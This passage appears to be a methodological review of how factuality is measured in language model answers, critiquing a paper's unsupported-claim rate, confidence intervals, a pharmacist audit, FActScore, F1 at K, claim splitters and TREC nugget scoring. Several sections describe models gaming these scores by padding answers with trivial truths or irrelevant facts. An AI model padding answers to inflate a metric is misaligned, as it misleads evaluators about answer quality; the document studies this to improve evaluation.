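An error in one table row could not explain the difference. Kan also tested a version that scores the evidence but selects nothing. It had the same PAU and PAU precision as retrieval without selection, so both versions expressed the same claims. Under the printed formula, their UCCRs must be equal, at 15/314 = 0.048 on the development questions. Kan reports 0.0860 for one and 0.1943 for the other, or 27 and 61 unsupported claims out of 314. Since only 15 claims in the set were not usable, at least 46 of those 61 must be labelled usable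 in the reference.

The reported UCCR must therefore use some other test of support, which the paper does not define. The paper names the scripts that regenerate its tables but does not link to the repository, and no public copy of the code appears to be available.

Kan describes UCCR as a measure "within the certificate definition", and the certificate records each claim's status, evidence and relation scores. The calculation may therefore check the system's own record, for instance whether the recorded support score is high enough. If so, any system that states only the claims that pass its own check would automatically score zero. The results fit this explanation, since all seven systems that filter claims before answering have a UCCR of zero and all four that do not have a rate above zero.

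Conflict disclosure, which Kan says the risk figures ignore, does not explain the gap for the binary system. Even if UCCR excuses a claim when the answer tells the reader about the dispute, this system can only answer or abstain, so it cannot disclose a conflict. Its reported UCCR is still zero, with 14 and 19 non-usable claims among those it expressed.

In the direct answer's row, the PAU of 0.7860 is too low for the F1 of 0.9755. The F1 fits a system that expressed all 314 claims, but the PAU corresponds to only 235 of the 299 usable ones. The UCCR of 0.2070 corresponds to 65 unsupported claims. If PAU in this row counts only claims that pass the undisclosed test, then 64 of the 65 claims that failed were usable and only one was labelled non-usable. The same calculation for the test questions gives 69 usable claims among 70 failures. On this reading, which is only an inference, the measure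 penalised usable claims and passed nearly all the disputed ones.

The reported rate also doesn't change when the evidence is wrong. Kan shuffled the evidence for the questions with new sources and new evidence, then reran the full selector. UCCR stayed at zero, and PAU was 1.0000 on development questions and 0.9710 on test questions. Under the printed formula, the rate rose from 2/80 to 4/82 on development questions and from 6/75 to 9/76 on test questions. Even those figures probably understate the problem, because the labels still describe each claim's original evidence. A usable claim that cites a passage about something else is unsupported in the ordinary sense, but neither calculation counts it as unsupported.

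A smaller test on 20 synthetic questions, which Kan kept apart from the main results, has a similar oddity. The full selector's UCCR and PAU were both zero. Kan attributes the zero PAU to a mismatch between the labels and the system's interface. If the selector expressed no critical claims in this test, its UCCR is zero only by the convention for an empty denominator. If it expressed any, none were usable, and the printed formula would give a UCCR of 1.

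### What zero errors in 302 claims would show

Even if the reported zero error rate measured what readers care about, it would still be an estimate from a limited number of claims. Kan gives two intervals for it, and they differ a good deal.

One interval for the zero error rate comes from the same bootstrap resampling of questions that Kan used for the other scores. It had to run from 0.0000 to 0.0000, because a sample drawn from data without errors contains no errors. The interval for the selector's PAU on the development questions runs from 1.0000 to 1.0000 for the same reason.

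Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine this problem for tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), also shrinks to zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, both for simple proportions and for F1. For proportions, they recommend the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval.

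Kan also reports the Wilson interval. With no errors in n claims, its upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 302 claims this is 3.84/305.84 = 0.0126, and for 306 claims it is 0.0124. Zero observed errors are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, or roughly one critical claim in 80. For the PAU of 299 out of 299, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.987.

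The rule of three, a shortcut used in medicine, gives an upper limit on an event's rate when no events are observed. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which for 302 claims is 0.0099. This limit is slightly below the Wilson limit because it puts the whole 5% on one side.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug studies, recommends this rule but also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and a trial in which nobody checked for liver damage would also report zero cases. Detection is the larger concern for Kan's zero. With the eight test claims from the recount, the Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 5.1%, entirely above the upper limit that Kan gives for zero. The choice of definition changes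 the result by more than sampling error does, and a larger test set would not remove the difference between the two figures.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. In the test set, the subgroup of questions that Kan classifies under dosage has only 12 questions. Even if the selector stated a claim for all 12 and made no error, the Wilson upper limit for its error rate on them would be 24%.

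These limits also assume that the claims are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals can be much too narrow when questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage, because a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Many of Kan's questions draw on drug labels, and several may draw on the same label. Kan's paper measures how much evidence the test questions share with the training questions but not with each other, so the uncertainty may be greater than 1.3%.

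### Predicting the action without reading the evidence

The weak labels matter most for action accuracy, and Kan shows that much of that accuracy can be achieved without reading any evidence. One control looks up the question's intent, such as dosage or pregnancy, and predicts the most common action for that intent in the training data. It chose the right action for 283 of 314 development questions (0.9013) and 285 of 319 test questions (0.8934). The full selector got 289 and 287 right, so reading the documents added six correct actions on the development set and two on the test set.

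A lookup that also uses the question's source got 292 and 297 correct, better than the full selector. Another lookup, based on the source and the type of claim, got 293 and 296.

How Kan built the labels explains much of this. The rules that assign them use the type of source and the type of claim, for example when converting PubMedQA's original answers into actions. The selector also has rules based on the source. An explicit dosing instruction from an openFDA drug label can raise a claim's support score, and evidence from a review article in the PubMed set can reduce a full answer to a partial one for some types of claim. The selector never sees the reference label, but two sets of rules that use the same cues will often agree, whether or not a pharmacist would agree with either.

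The evidence has some influence. Shuffling it reduced the full selector's correct actions from 289 to 262 on development questions and from 287 to 258 on test questions. Shuffling the intents reduced them to 155 and 149. These tests show that the selector uses both inputs, but they don't measure how much each adds, because a wrong input can mislead a system more than a missing one. The lookup by intent better indicates what a system can achieve without evidence.

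On questions with new sources, where evidence might be expected to matter more, the full selector did worse than the lookup by source and intent. It got 64 of 82 and 60 of 78 right, while the lookup got 68 and 65. Shuffling the evidence lowered the selector's results to 58 and 49, so it was clearly using the evidence on the test questions.

Kan reports all of these controls without playing them down, and responds that a lookup produces no certificate. That is a good reason to prefer the selector in practice, because a pharmacist may want to see the passage that supports a dose.

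This reply is weaker as an explanation of the scores, because each question has only one claim, so choosing the claims and choosing the action are almost the same decision. A lookup could select claims by stating the claim when it predicted "full" or "partial" and withholding it when it predicted "conflict". Kan did not score such a system, so the paper does not show how much of the selector's PAU and precision depends on reading the evidence. Stating every claim scores nearly as well on these two measures, which leaves little room for any method to show an advantage.

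### The pharmacist audit

To check how well the weak labels match expert judgement, Kan had 100 items re-examined against official sources, in what the paper calls pharmacist adjudication. After an initial pass, a second pass covered the whole set, and a third rechecked web sources for each item whose audited label still disagreed with the weak one. The audited and weak labels agreed on 73 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5027.

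Kan gives the totals for the audited labels and the number of changes of each kind, which is enough to rebuild the full table. For example, the audit labelled 49 items as fully supported. Of these, 11 had originally been labelled as conditional and two as conflicts, so the other 36 kept their original label.

| Weak label | Audited: full support | Audited: conditional support | Audited: conflict | Total |
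|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 36 | 11 | 0 | 47 |
| Conditional support | 11 | 35 | 0 | 46 |
| Conflict | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 49 | 49 | 2 | 100 |

The rebuilt table reproduces Kan's kappa. Observed agreement is (36 + 35 + 2)/100 = 0.73. Expected agreement is 0.47 × 0.49 + 0.46 × 0.49 + 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.4571, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.4571)/(1 − 0.4571) = 0.5027.

Kan correctly emphasises that most of the disagreements, 22 of 27, are between full and conditional support. These 22 don't affect UCCR or PAU, since both labels make a claim usable, but they do affect action accuracy, which depends on telling the two apart. A system that reproduced every weak label would have matched the pharmacist on only 73% of these items. The full selector matches about 90% of the weak labels on the test questions. If the audited items resemble those questions, its agreement with the pharmacist could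 be from 63% to 83%, depending on whether its departures from the weak labels are mistakes or corrections. Kan does not report the selector's score on the audited labels, which would show the actual agreement.

In the other five disagreements, the audit overturned a "conflict" label. There were only seven such labels, so the Wilson interval for the share overturned is wide, from 36% to 92%. Even 36% would be a serious error rate for the one label that marks claims as non-usable.

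These errors also affect the recount. Some of the three and eight non-usable claims that the full selector expressed may have been usable, which would make 0.0099 and 0.0261 too high. The opposite error, labelling a contradicted claim as usable, would be more dangerous. The audit found no such errors among the 93 items with a usable weak label, but the Wilson upper limit for zero in 93 is 4.0%. At that rate, 12 of 299 claims would be mislabelled, more than the number of non-usable claims the recount found in either set. The labels are therefore too uncertain to establish an error rate near 1%, whichever formula is used.

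Kan's paper does not say how many pharmacists took part in the audit, how often they agreed with each other, or whether they could see the weak labels while judging. The third pass reviewed only disagreements, so it could correct mistaken ones but could not detect agreements that arose by chance. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with language models, used a similar step. Its annotators reviewed only the items on which they had differed from an LLM judge, this time with the judge's label and reasons in view. That paper warns readers not to treat the result as an independent measure of agreement. The third pass in Kan's audit changed no labels, so it did not inflate the 73%, but it also did not recheck the 73 items already in agreement.

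### Kappa when one label is rare

UCCR and PAU use a label only to determine whether a claim is usable. Merging full and conditional support reduces the audit to two categories. Of the 100 items, 93 are then usable under the weak labels and 98 under the audit, and the two agree on 95.

Kappa nevertheless falls from 0.50 to 0.43. Because almost everything is labeled usable in both sets, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.93 × 0.98 + 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.9128. That leaves 0.0872 of possible agreement beyond chance. The observed agreement exceeds chance by 0.0372, so kappa is 0.0372 / 0.0872 = 0.43.

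*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* isolates the effect with data from eye examinations. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Both said yes for 52 of those 53 eyes, and kappa was only 0.18. When the paper changed the split to 27 eyes where both said yes and 26 where both said no, keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises a more basic objection to using kappa for this purpose. It argues that kappa measures consistency between two labellers, whereas an evaluator with trustworthy reference labels wants to know how accurate the other labels are. Correcting for chance is then irrelevant. The paper also criticises plain accuracy, because a labeller can raise it by always choosing the common label. In Kan's audit, calling every item usable would agree with the pharmacist on 98 items, three more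 than the weak labels do.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy for each true category. If we treat the audited labels as correct, the weak labels caught both real conflicts and accepted 93 of the 98 usable items, so balanced accuracy is (2/2 + 93/98)/2 = 0.97. Half of that score depends on only two items. The score is also high even though five of the seven conflict labels were wrong, because five errors are a small share of the 98 usable items.

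A low kappa can reflect real disagreement about the cases that matter, not just the rarity of a label. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three language models that marked medical answers for features such as whether the answer mentioned a resource for the patient. For that feature, the models agreed on most answers because they nearly always marked it absent, but the low kappa showed that they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions.

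In Kan's audit, the rarity of conflicts lowers kappa, and the labels also disagree about which items are conflicts. The figures 0.95, 0.43 and 0.97 all describe the same 100 items, so the table of counts is more useful than any one of them.

Kan interprets the audit cautiously, saying that the weak labels contain real medical information but fall short of expert labels, and that the paper's results do not validate clinical safety. Kan did not use the audit to tune the system or correct the main labels. Even a small further audit could be quite informative, because the two main sets contain only 35 conflict questions and a pharmacist could check them all.

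## Long answers scored by supported facts and by F1 at K

Each of Kan's test questions has one candidate claim, so an evaluator knows in advance what a complete answer contains. A generated biography may make 40 claims, and the evaluator has no list of the claims it should contain. The first widely used metric for long answers therefore measured only precision, and later metrics added a rough form of recall.

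### The share of supported facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, set the pattern that most later metrics follow. They asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked every fact against English Wikipedia. The score of one answer is

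f = (facts that Wikipedia supports) / (all atomic facts in the answer)

and a system's FActScore is the mean of f over the prompts it answered. Every fact has the same weight.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and PerplexityAI 9.3%. Counting those refusals as zero would reduce their scores to 50.0% and 64.9%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by refusing more often or stating fewer facts, and they leave recall to later work. Their published code penalises answers with fewer than ten facts, though, as Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) note in *MedScore*.

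The score also depends heavily on the source used to check the claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the claims in a set of biographies first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for systems that gave long answers, and it changed their ranking.

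### Padding an answer with trivial truths

A system can raise its precision by repeating obvious facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show an ordinary machine-written biography of the footballer Adil Rami that scores 81.5%. They then prompted the model to state something obviously true about Rami and repeat it in different words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. Text of this kind can score 100%. Another example is a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is human.

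Padding can also hide errors. Suppose a biography contains ten facts, five of them false, so it scores 50%. Adding 40 truisms raises the score to 45/50, or 90%, without correcting any of the errors. Jiang and colleagues tested this by falsifying about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and then adding trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

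Their remedy, Core, selects claims after the splitting step and before the check against a source. It first needs some statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists". A model estimates the probability P of each claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is −log P. A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, under two constraints:

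- No chosen claim may imply another, which removes paraphrases.
- At least a fixed share of the chosen claims must follow from the text they came from, because splitters sometimes invent things.

The weights also prevent a system from scoring well by listing every possibility. An answer that says both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails gets one of two facts right, but Core selects the combined claim, "heads and tails", because it is more informative. That claim is false, so the answer scores zero.

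To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, to write uninformative or repetitive answers. They scored the biographies with FActScore and the medical answers with SAFE, a similar metric that uses web search. The table gives precision without Core, then with it.

| Answers | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% / 49.6% | 83.4% / 71.3% |
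| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% / 36.2% | 83.6% / 4.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% / 21.9% | 87.3% / 1.8% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% / 0.7% | 49.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% / 5.4% | 39.5% / 0.1% |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Core reverses that ranking, but it also lowered the score of the ordinary medical answers by 12 points. Huang and colleagues applied it to a small hand-labelled set of medical claims, where it removed 9 of 28 valid claims and 4 of 11 invalid ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The score with Core is still a form of precision, so it does not detect omissions.

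### Recall without a list of facts

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, introduced both SAFE and a recall term for long answers. In place of the missing list, the evaluator picks a number, K, of supported facts that would count as complete. For an answer with T facts, of which S are supported:

- Precision = S/T
- Recall at K = min(S/K, 1)
- F1 at K = the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S = 0.

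When S is no larger than K, F1 at K simplifies to 2S/(T + K). This is the ordinary F1 formula with K in place of the number of usable claims. The evaluator assumes that number without knowing which claims are usable.

The recall term penalizes answers that say almost nothing. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training a model to be more factual. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, wrote biographies that averaged 0.6 claims. These had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.374, but a recall of only 0.019 and the lowest F1.

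However, the choice of K can determine which of two reasonable answers scores higher. Suppose answer A has 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts, for a precision of 0.80, and answer B has 20 supported facts and one unsupported fact, for a precision of 0.95.

| K | F1 at K, answer A | F1 at K, answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A scores higher than B when K is above 24 and lower when K is below 24. The right K depends on how much the reader wanted to know, which can't be determined from the two answers.

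*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K from data. Its metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search. For each type of prompt, K is the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models tested. K was 26 for biographies, 24 for continuations of non-fiction books and 21 for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With these values of K, A would beat B if the two answers were biographies, tie if they were book continuations and lose if they were explanations.

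Setting K to the median also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the test. The median includes unsupported claims, so adding several models that make many inaccurate claims raises K for every model. When Amatya and colleagues changed the pool of models, F1 at K changed by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The effect they were trying to measure was much smaller, with the best of the five training methods raising F1 on biographies from 0.370 to 0.383.

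Song and colleagues concede that the metric favours long answers, and that longer answers are not always better. In their results, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and another 56.0. They attribute the gap to the first version's shorter answers, which had about nine sentences compared with 16 for the second.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reject K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report S directly. They also object that S/K can exceed 1, although VeriScore's published formula caps it at 1. Reporting both precision and S seems better, because readers can then apply whatever K suits their purpose.

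### True facts that nobody needed

Any supported fact adds to S, even if the reader didn't need it. If answer B gained 20 true but irrelevant statements, its F1 at K = 64 would rise from 0.47 to 0.76 and exceed A's 0.70.

Models trained on such scores learn to exploit this. Chen and colleagues saw it in an early experiment when they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. The model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

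They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different rewards and tested it on six sets of questions. A language model also compared each answer with the untrained model's answer to produce a win rate, where 50% means no preference.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
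| Precision and preference over the untrained model | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row has the worst win rate, even though it has the best precision and the most supported facts, the two quantities used to calculate F1 at K. Chen and colleagues examined those answers and found general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The win rate comes from an LLM judge, and the researchers had no human ratings to check it against.

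Such filler is common even without a reward for it. Amatya and colleagues found at least one supported but irrelevant claim in roughly two-fifths of the long answers they tested, including those from the untrained model. Counting only relevant claims as correct lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. These drops are upper bounds because the LLM that judged relevance often removed relevant claims. In a hand check, its judgment was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

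The same hand check covered VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims, each labelled by two of the researchers. Where both labels agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections were correct. VeriScore therefore tends to understate precision, and a rejection is weak evidence of an actual error.

Instead of using K, recall can be measured against a list of facts taken from retrieved documents. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts facts from documents found for the question, ranks them by importance, and measures recall as the share of these facts that the answer states. Filler no longer raises the score, but the score depends on what the search returned. The lists average only 7 to 11 facts per question. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, no model had a precision above 14.1%, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT in the 2023 study. Newer models have probably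 not become that much worse at biographies. More likely, the retrieved passages omit most of what a good biography says.

### A closed list of claims

Recall is much easier to define when the evaluator supplies the facts. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025), a model receives an instruction and a list of claims to write from. In the full setting, it must state every claim and add nothing, and the score is F1. In the partial setting, it may leave claims out but still add nothing, so only precision counts. K is the number of claims supplied, and recall is the share of them that the answer states. A true statement from outside the list lowers precision and does not raise recall.

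Models made errors even on this fairly mechanical task. In the full setting, GPT-4o had a mean F1 of 90.5%, but only 27.9% of its answers were perfect. He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the task, which raised its mean F1 from 69.1% to 91.0%, with 28.0% of answers perfect. They describe the results as hallucination in over 70% of outputs, but that figure also counts omissions, since an answer that leaves out one claim and invents nothing still falls short of a perfect F1.

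In the partial setting, which isolates additions, the trained model had a higher mean precision than GPT-4o (93.3% against 90.2%). But GPT-4o added nothing unsupported in 67.7% of its answers, compared with about half for the trained model. GPT-4o would therefore better serve a reader who needs an answer with no unsupported claims.

One of the six full tasks deliberately supplies false claims, such as in a request for a biography of Oscar Wilde as a discoverer of quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 mostly refused and had an F1 of 1.0% on that task, which lowered its average from 83.0% on the other five tasks to 69.4% on all six. The refusals were arguably sensible, but the metric counts them as omissions because it treats any claim on the list as supported, even if it is false.

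Copying the list word for word earns a perfect score. He and colleagues therefore had a separate model rate how well answers followed the instruction, from 1 to 5. Copied lists averaged 2.01, and the original Llama model's answers averaged 3.75.

### Errors made while splitting

All these scores depend on a program that splits the answer into claims, and that program makes mistakes. Metropolitansky and Larson compared their splitter, Claimify, with three others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They broke each sentence into pieces of information, marked which were verifiable, and checked whether the extracted claims included each piece. For example, "the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two verifiable pieces and one opinion. A splitter that returns "the flag is iconic" and "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" keeps the opinion but loses both numbers.

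| Splitter | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable information kept | Unverifiable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's splitter seldom misstates an answer, but it missed 44% of the verifiable information, so any errors in that part go unchecked. The number of claims also varies almost fourfold between splitters, so a K derived with one is meaningless with another. A language model did most of the grading in this comparison. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the model's coverage labels.

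Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether claims had lost necessary context. Suppose an answer says that John Smith supported government regulation on a podcast about electric cars. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", and a search might then find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare. They wrote a second version of each claim that included all the available context, and checked both versions with Google Search. The verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of claims from the other three splitters. Some verdicts may have changed because the searches returned different pages, but missing context is a problem for all four splitters.

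Smaller hand checks of other splitters were more reassuring. Kartáč and colleagues found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 split passages from veterinary answers. Correcting the splits changed the scores by only 0.006 on average over the whole sample. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one of 410 claims misstated the answer it came from, and 13 could not be understood on their own.

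A faithful split of an answer into claims can still vary from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting makes verification more accurate when each part has its own evidence and reliable labels, but can make no difference or reduce accuracy when the labels are noisy or the evidence is coarse.

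### Conditional medical advice

Medical advice is harder to split into claims than biography because so much of it is conditional. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an answer advises that if the tests are rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's prompt turned this into several claims, including "The tests are rare", which was only a condition in the answer, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits that condition.

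Dropping a condition from a claim can hide a critical error. The leaflet in the earlier example halves the dose for kidney patients. If an answer tells these patients to take the usual dose, and the splitter drops the words about kidney disease, the remaining claim is that patients take the usual dose. The leaflet supports that claim, so the dangerous statement is scored as supported.

Huang and colleagues propose MedScore, a splitter that gives a language model the surrounding text, instructions to keep conditions, and eight worked medical examples. They tested it on 300 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors reply to patients. A language model had expanded the doctors' replies without changing the advice. The researchers then labelled the claims from three of these answers by hand.

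| Splitter | Claims per answer, all 300 | Valid claims, three answers | Claims missing a condition or qualifier, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 17 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 4 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 0 |

VeriScore lost no conditions, but it extracted very few claims, and none from 44 of the 300 answers. MedScore produced the most valid claims, though about a tenth of its output lacked a condition or qualifier. These error rates are imprecise because they come from only three answers, but the claim counts come from all 300.

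The final score depended heavily on the splitter. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the same answers scored 32.0% with FActScore's splitter, 70.5% with MedScore's and 81.9% with VeriScore's. With the original doctors' replies as the source, the scores were 80.9%, 93.4% and 94.4%. VeriScore's figures exclude the 44 answers from which it extracted no claims. Scoring those as zero would reduce its 81.9% to about 70%, slightly below MedScore.

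## Vital and minor facts: the TREC evaluation and answers with one planted error

FActScore and F1 at K give every claim the same weight, so a wrong answer to the reader's question lowers the score no more than a wrong date in an aside does. Since 2003, researchers who evaluate search systems have partly addressed this problem by listing the facts that a good answer should contain and marking the essential ones. The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where trained assessors grade the systems that research groups submit.

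### Nuggets and how TREC scores them

A nugget is a fact that an assessor can judge as either present in an answer or absent from it. The assessor reads documents relevant to the question and lists the nuggets, marking each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential. The assessor then reads every system's answer and records which nuggets it contains, regardless of wording. The list serves as the set of usable claims U, and the share of it that an answer contains is a form of recall.

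The TREC 2024 RAG track used 301 questions from Bing's search logs, such as why cancer rates are higher on the east coast. Answers could be up to 400 words. Research groups submitted 146 runs, each containing one system's answers to all the questions. NIST's assessors had time to grade 45 runs on 56 questions.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a program that does the same work with GPT-4o. It reads the relevant passages in batches, updates a list of up to 30 nuggets after each batch, labels each nugget vital or okay, and keeps at most 20. It then decides whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

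*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the track, defines the scores. Let s be 1 for a nugget the answer fully contains, 0.5 for one it partly contains and 0 for one it lacks.

- All = the sum of s over all nuggets / the number of nuggets.
- Vital = the same calculation over the vital nuggets only.
- Weighted = (the sum of s over vital nuggets + half the sum of s over okay nuggets) / (the number of vital nuggets + half the number of okay nuggets).

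Each score also has a strict version, in which a nugget that the answer only partly contains counts as 0. The track's main score is the strict version of Vital.

The same report includes one answer with two complete gradings, enough to calculate all six scores. The question is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. In one grading, GPT-4o wrote the nuggets and checked the answer. In the other, a NIST assessor edited a machine-written draft of the nugget list and checked the answer by hand.

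| Score | GPT-4o's list and grading | Assessor's list and grading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5/15 = 0.63 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| All, strict | 6/15 = 0.40 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| Vital | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Vital, strict | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Weighted | 7.5/12 = 0.63 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Weighted, strict | 5/12 = 0.42 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The two gradings differ on the answer as well as the list. GPT-4o accepted the answer's statement that rulers transported captives to the coast as containing the nugget about transport to "coastal slave forts". The assessor did not, presumably because the answer mentions no forts. For the statement that the rulers received guns, the assessor gave full credit and GPT-4o only partial credit.

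All six scores measure only recall. Pradeep and colleagues say they do not consider hallucinations, so an answer that contained every vital nugget and an invented drug dose would score 1. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and only the 400-word limit restrained padding. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a separate study, examines whether the cited documents support the answers that 45 systems gave to 36 questions.

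The 2025 track also kept the two evaluations separate. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports "weighted recall" for the support evaluation, but this is a form of precision because its denominator is the number of sentences in the answer.

The strict vital score is also coarse when the list has few vital nuggets. With three, it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. For this reason, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which applied the method to answers from a public chatbot comparison site, used All instead.

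### Whole systems and single questions

To compare automatic scores with human ones, TREC's organisers rank the systems by each and calculate Kendall's tau. This is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

For the strict vital score averaged over questions, Pradeep and colleagues found a tau of 0.887 between the rankings from the fully automatic process and those from the process in which assessors edited the nuggets and graded the answers. If there were no ties, the two rankings would agree on about 94% of pairs. On 20 other questions, where assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727. Part of that drop comes from using fewer questions, since cutting the first set to 20 lowered its tau to 0.826.

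Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. When the researchers ranked the systems separately for each of the 36 questions and averaged the results, tau was 0.490, which means about three in four pairs of systems were in the same order, compared with two in four by chance. Averaging scores across questions cancels out mistakes on particular ones, which helps when choosing between systems but not when checking whether a particular answer left out something vital. Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic process inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

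Keeping the assessors' edited list and automating only the grading raised the figure for single questions from 0.490 to 0.662, so a good part of the disagreement was about what belongs on the list. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a draft list and about two and a half hours to write one from scratch. Grading also takes much of their time, so Pradeep and colleagues suggest having people edit the lists and a model grade the answers when there are many.

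The high agreement on whole systems also calls for some caution, because a wide field with many weak systems is easy to rank. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Clarke and Dietz of automatic relevance judgements, in which tau was 0.89 over 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20.

Li and colleagues also tested automatic nuggets on a newer TREC track, in which systems write reports from news in four languages. The strong result from 2024 did not carry over to this track, where their automatic nuggets and grading reached a tau of 0.505 against fully human scores. Human-written nuggets with the same automatic grader reached only 0.578, so most of the disagreement on this track came from the grading.

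Li and colleagues also found that ten of the systems under test received inflated scores when a Llama model generated the nuggets. These systems had been built around a tool that also used Llama to generate nuggets. The researchers attribute the inflation to circularity, meaning that the systems were writing to a list much like the one used to grade them. The cluster of inflated scores disappeared when a Claude model generated the nuggets.

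#### Were the machine assessors stricter?

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the LLM was somewhat stricter than NIST's assessors. The table shows the share of nuggets that the LLM and the assessors each found in the answers. Both rows in a pair use the same nuggets and answers.

| Nuggets | Grader | Fully contained | Partly contained | Not contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
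| Edited by assessors | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by assessors | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| Written by assessors | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

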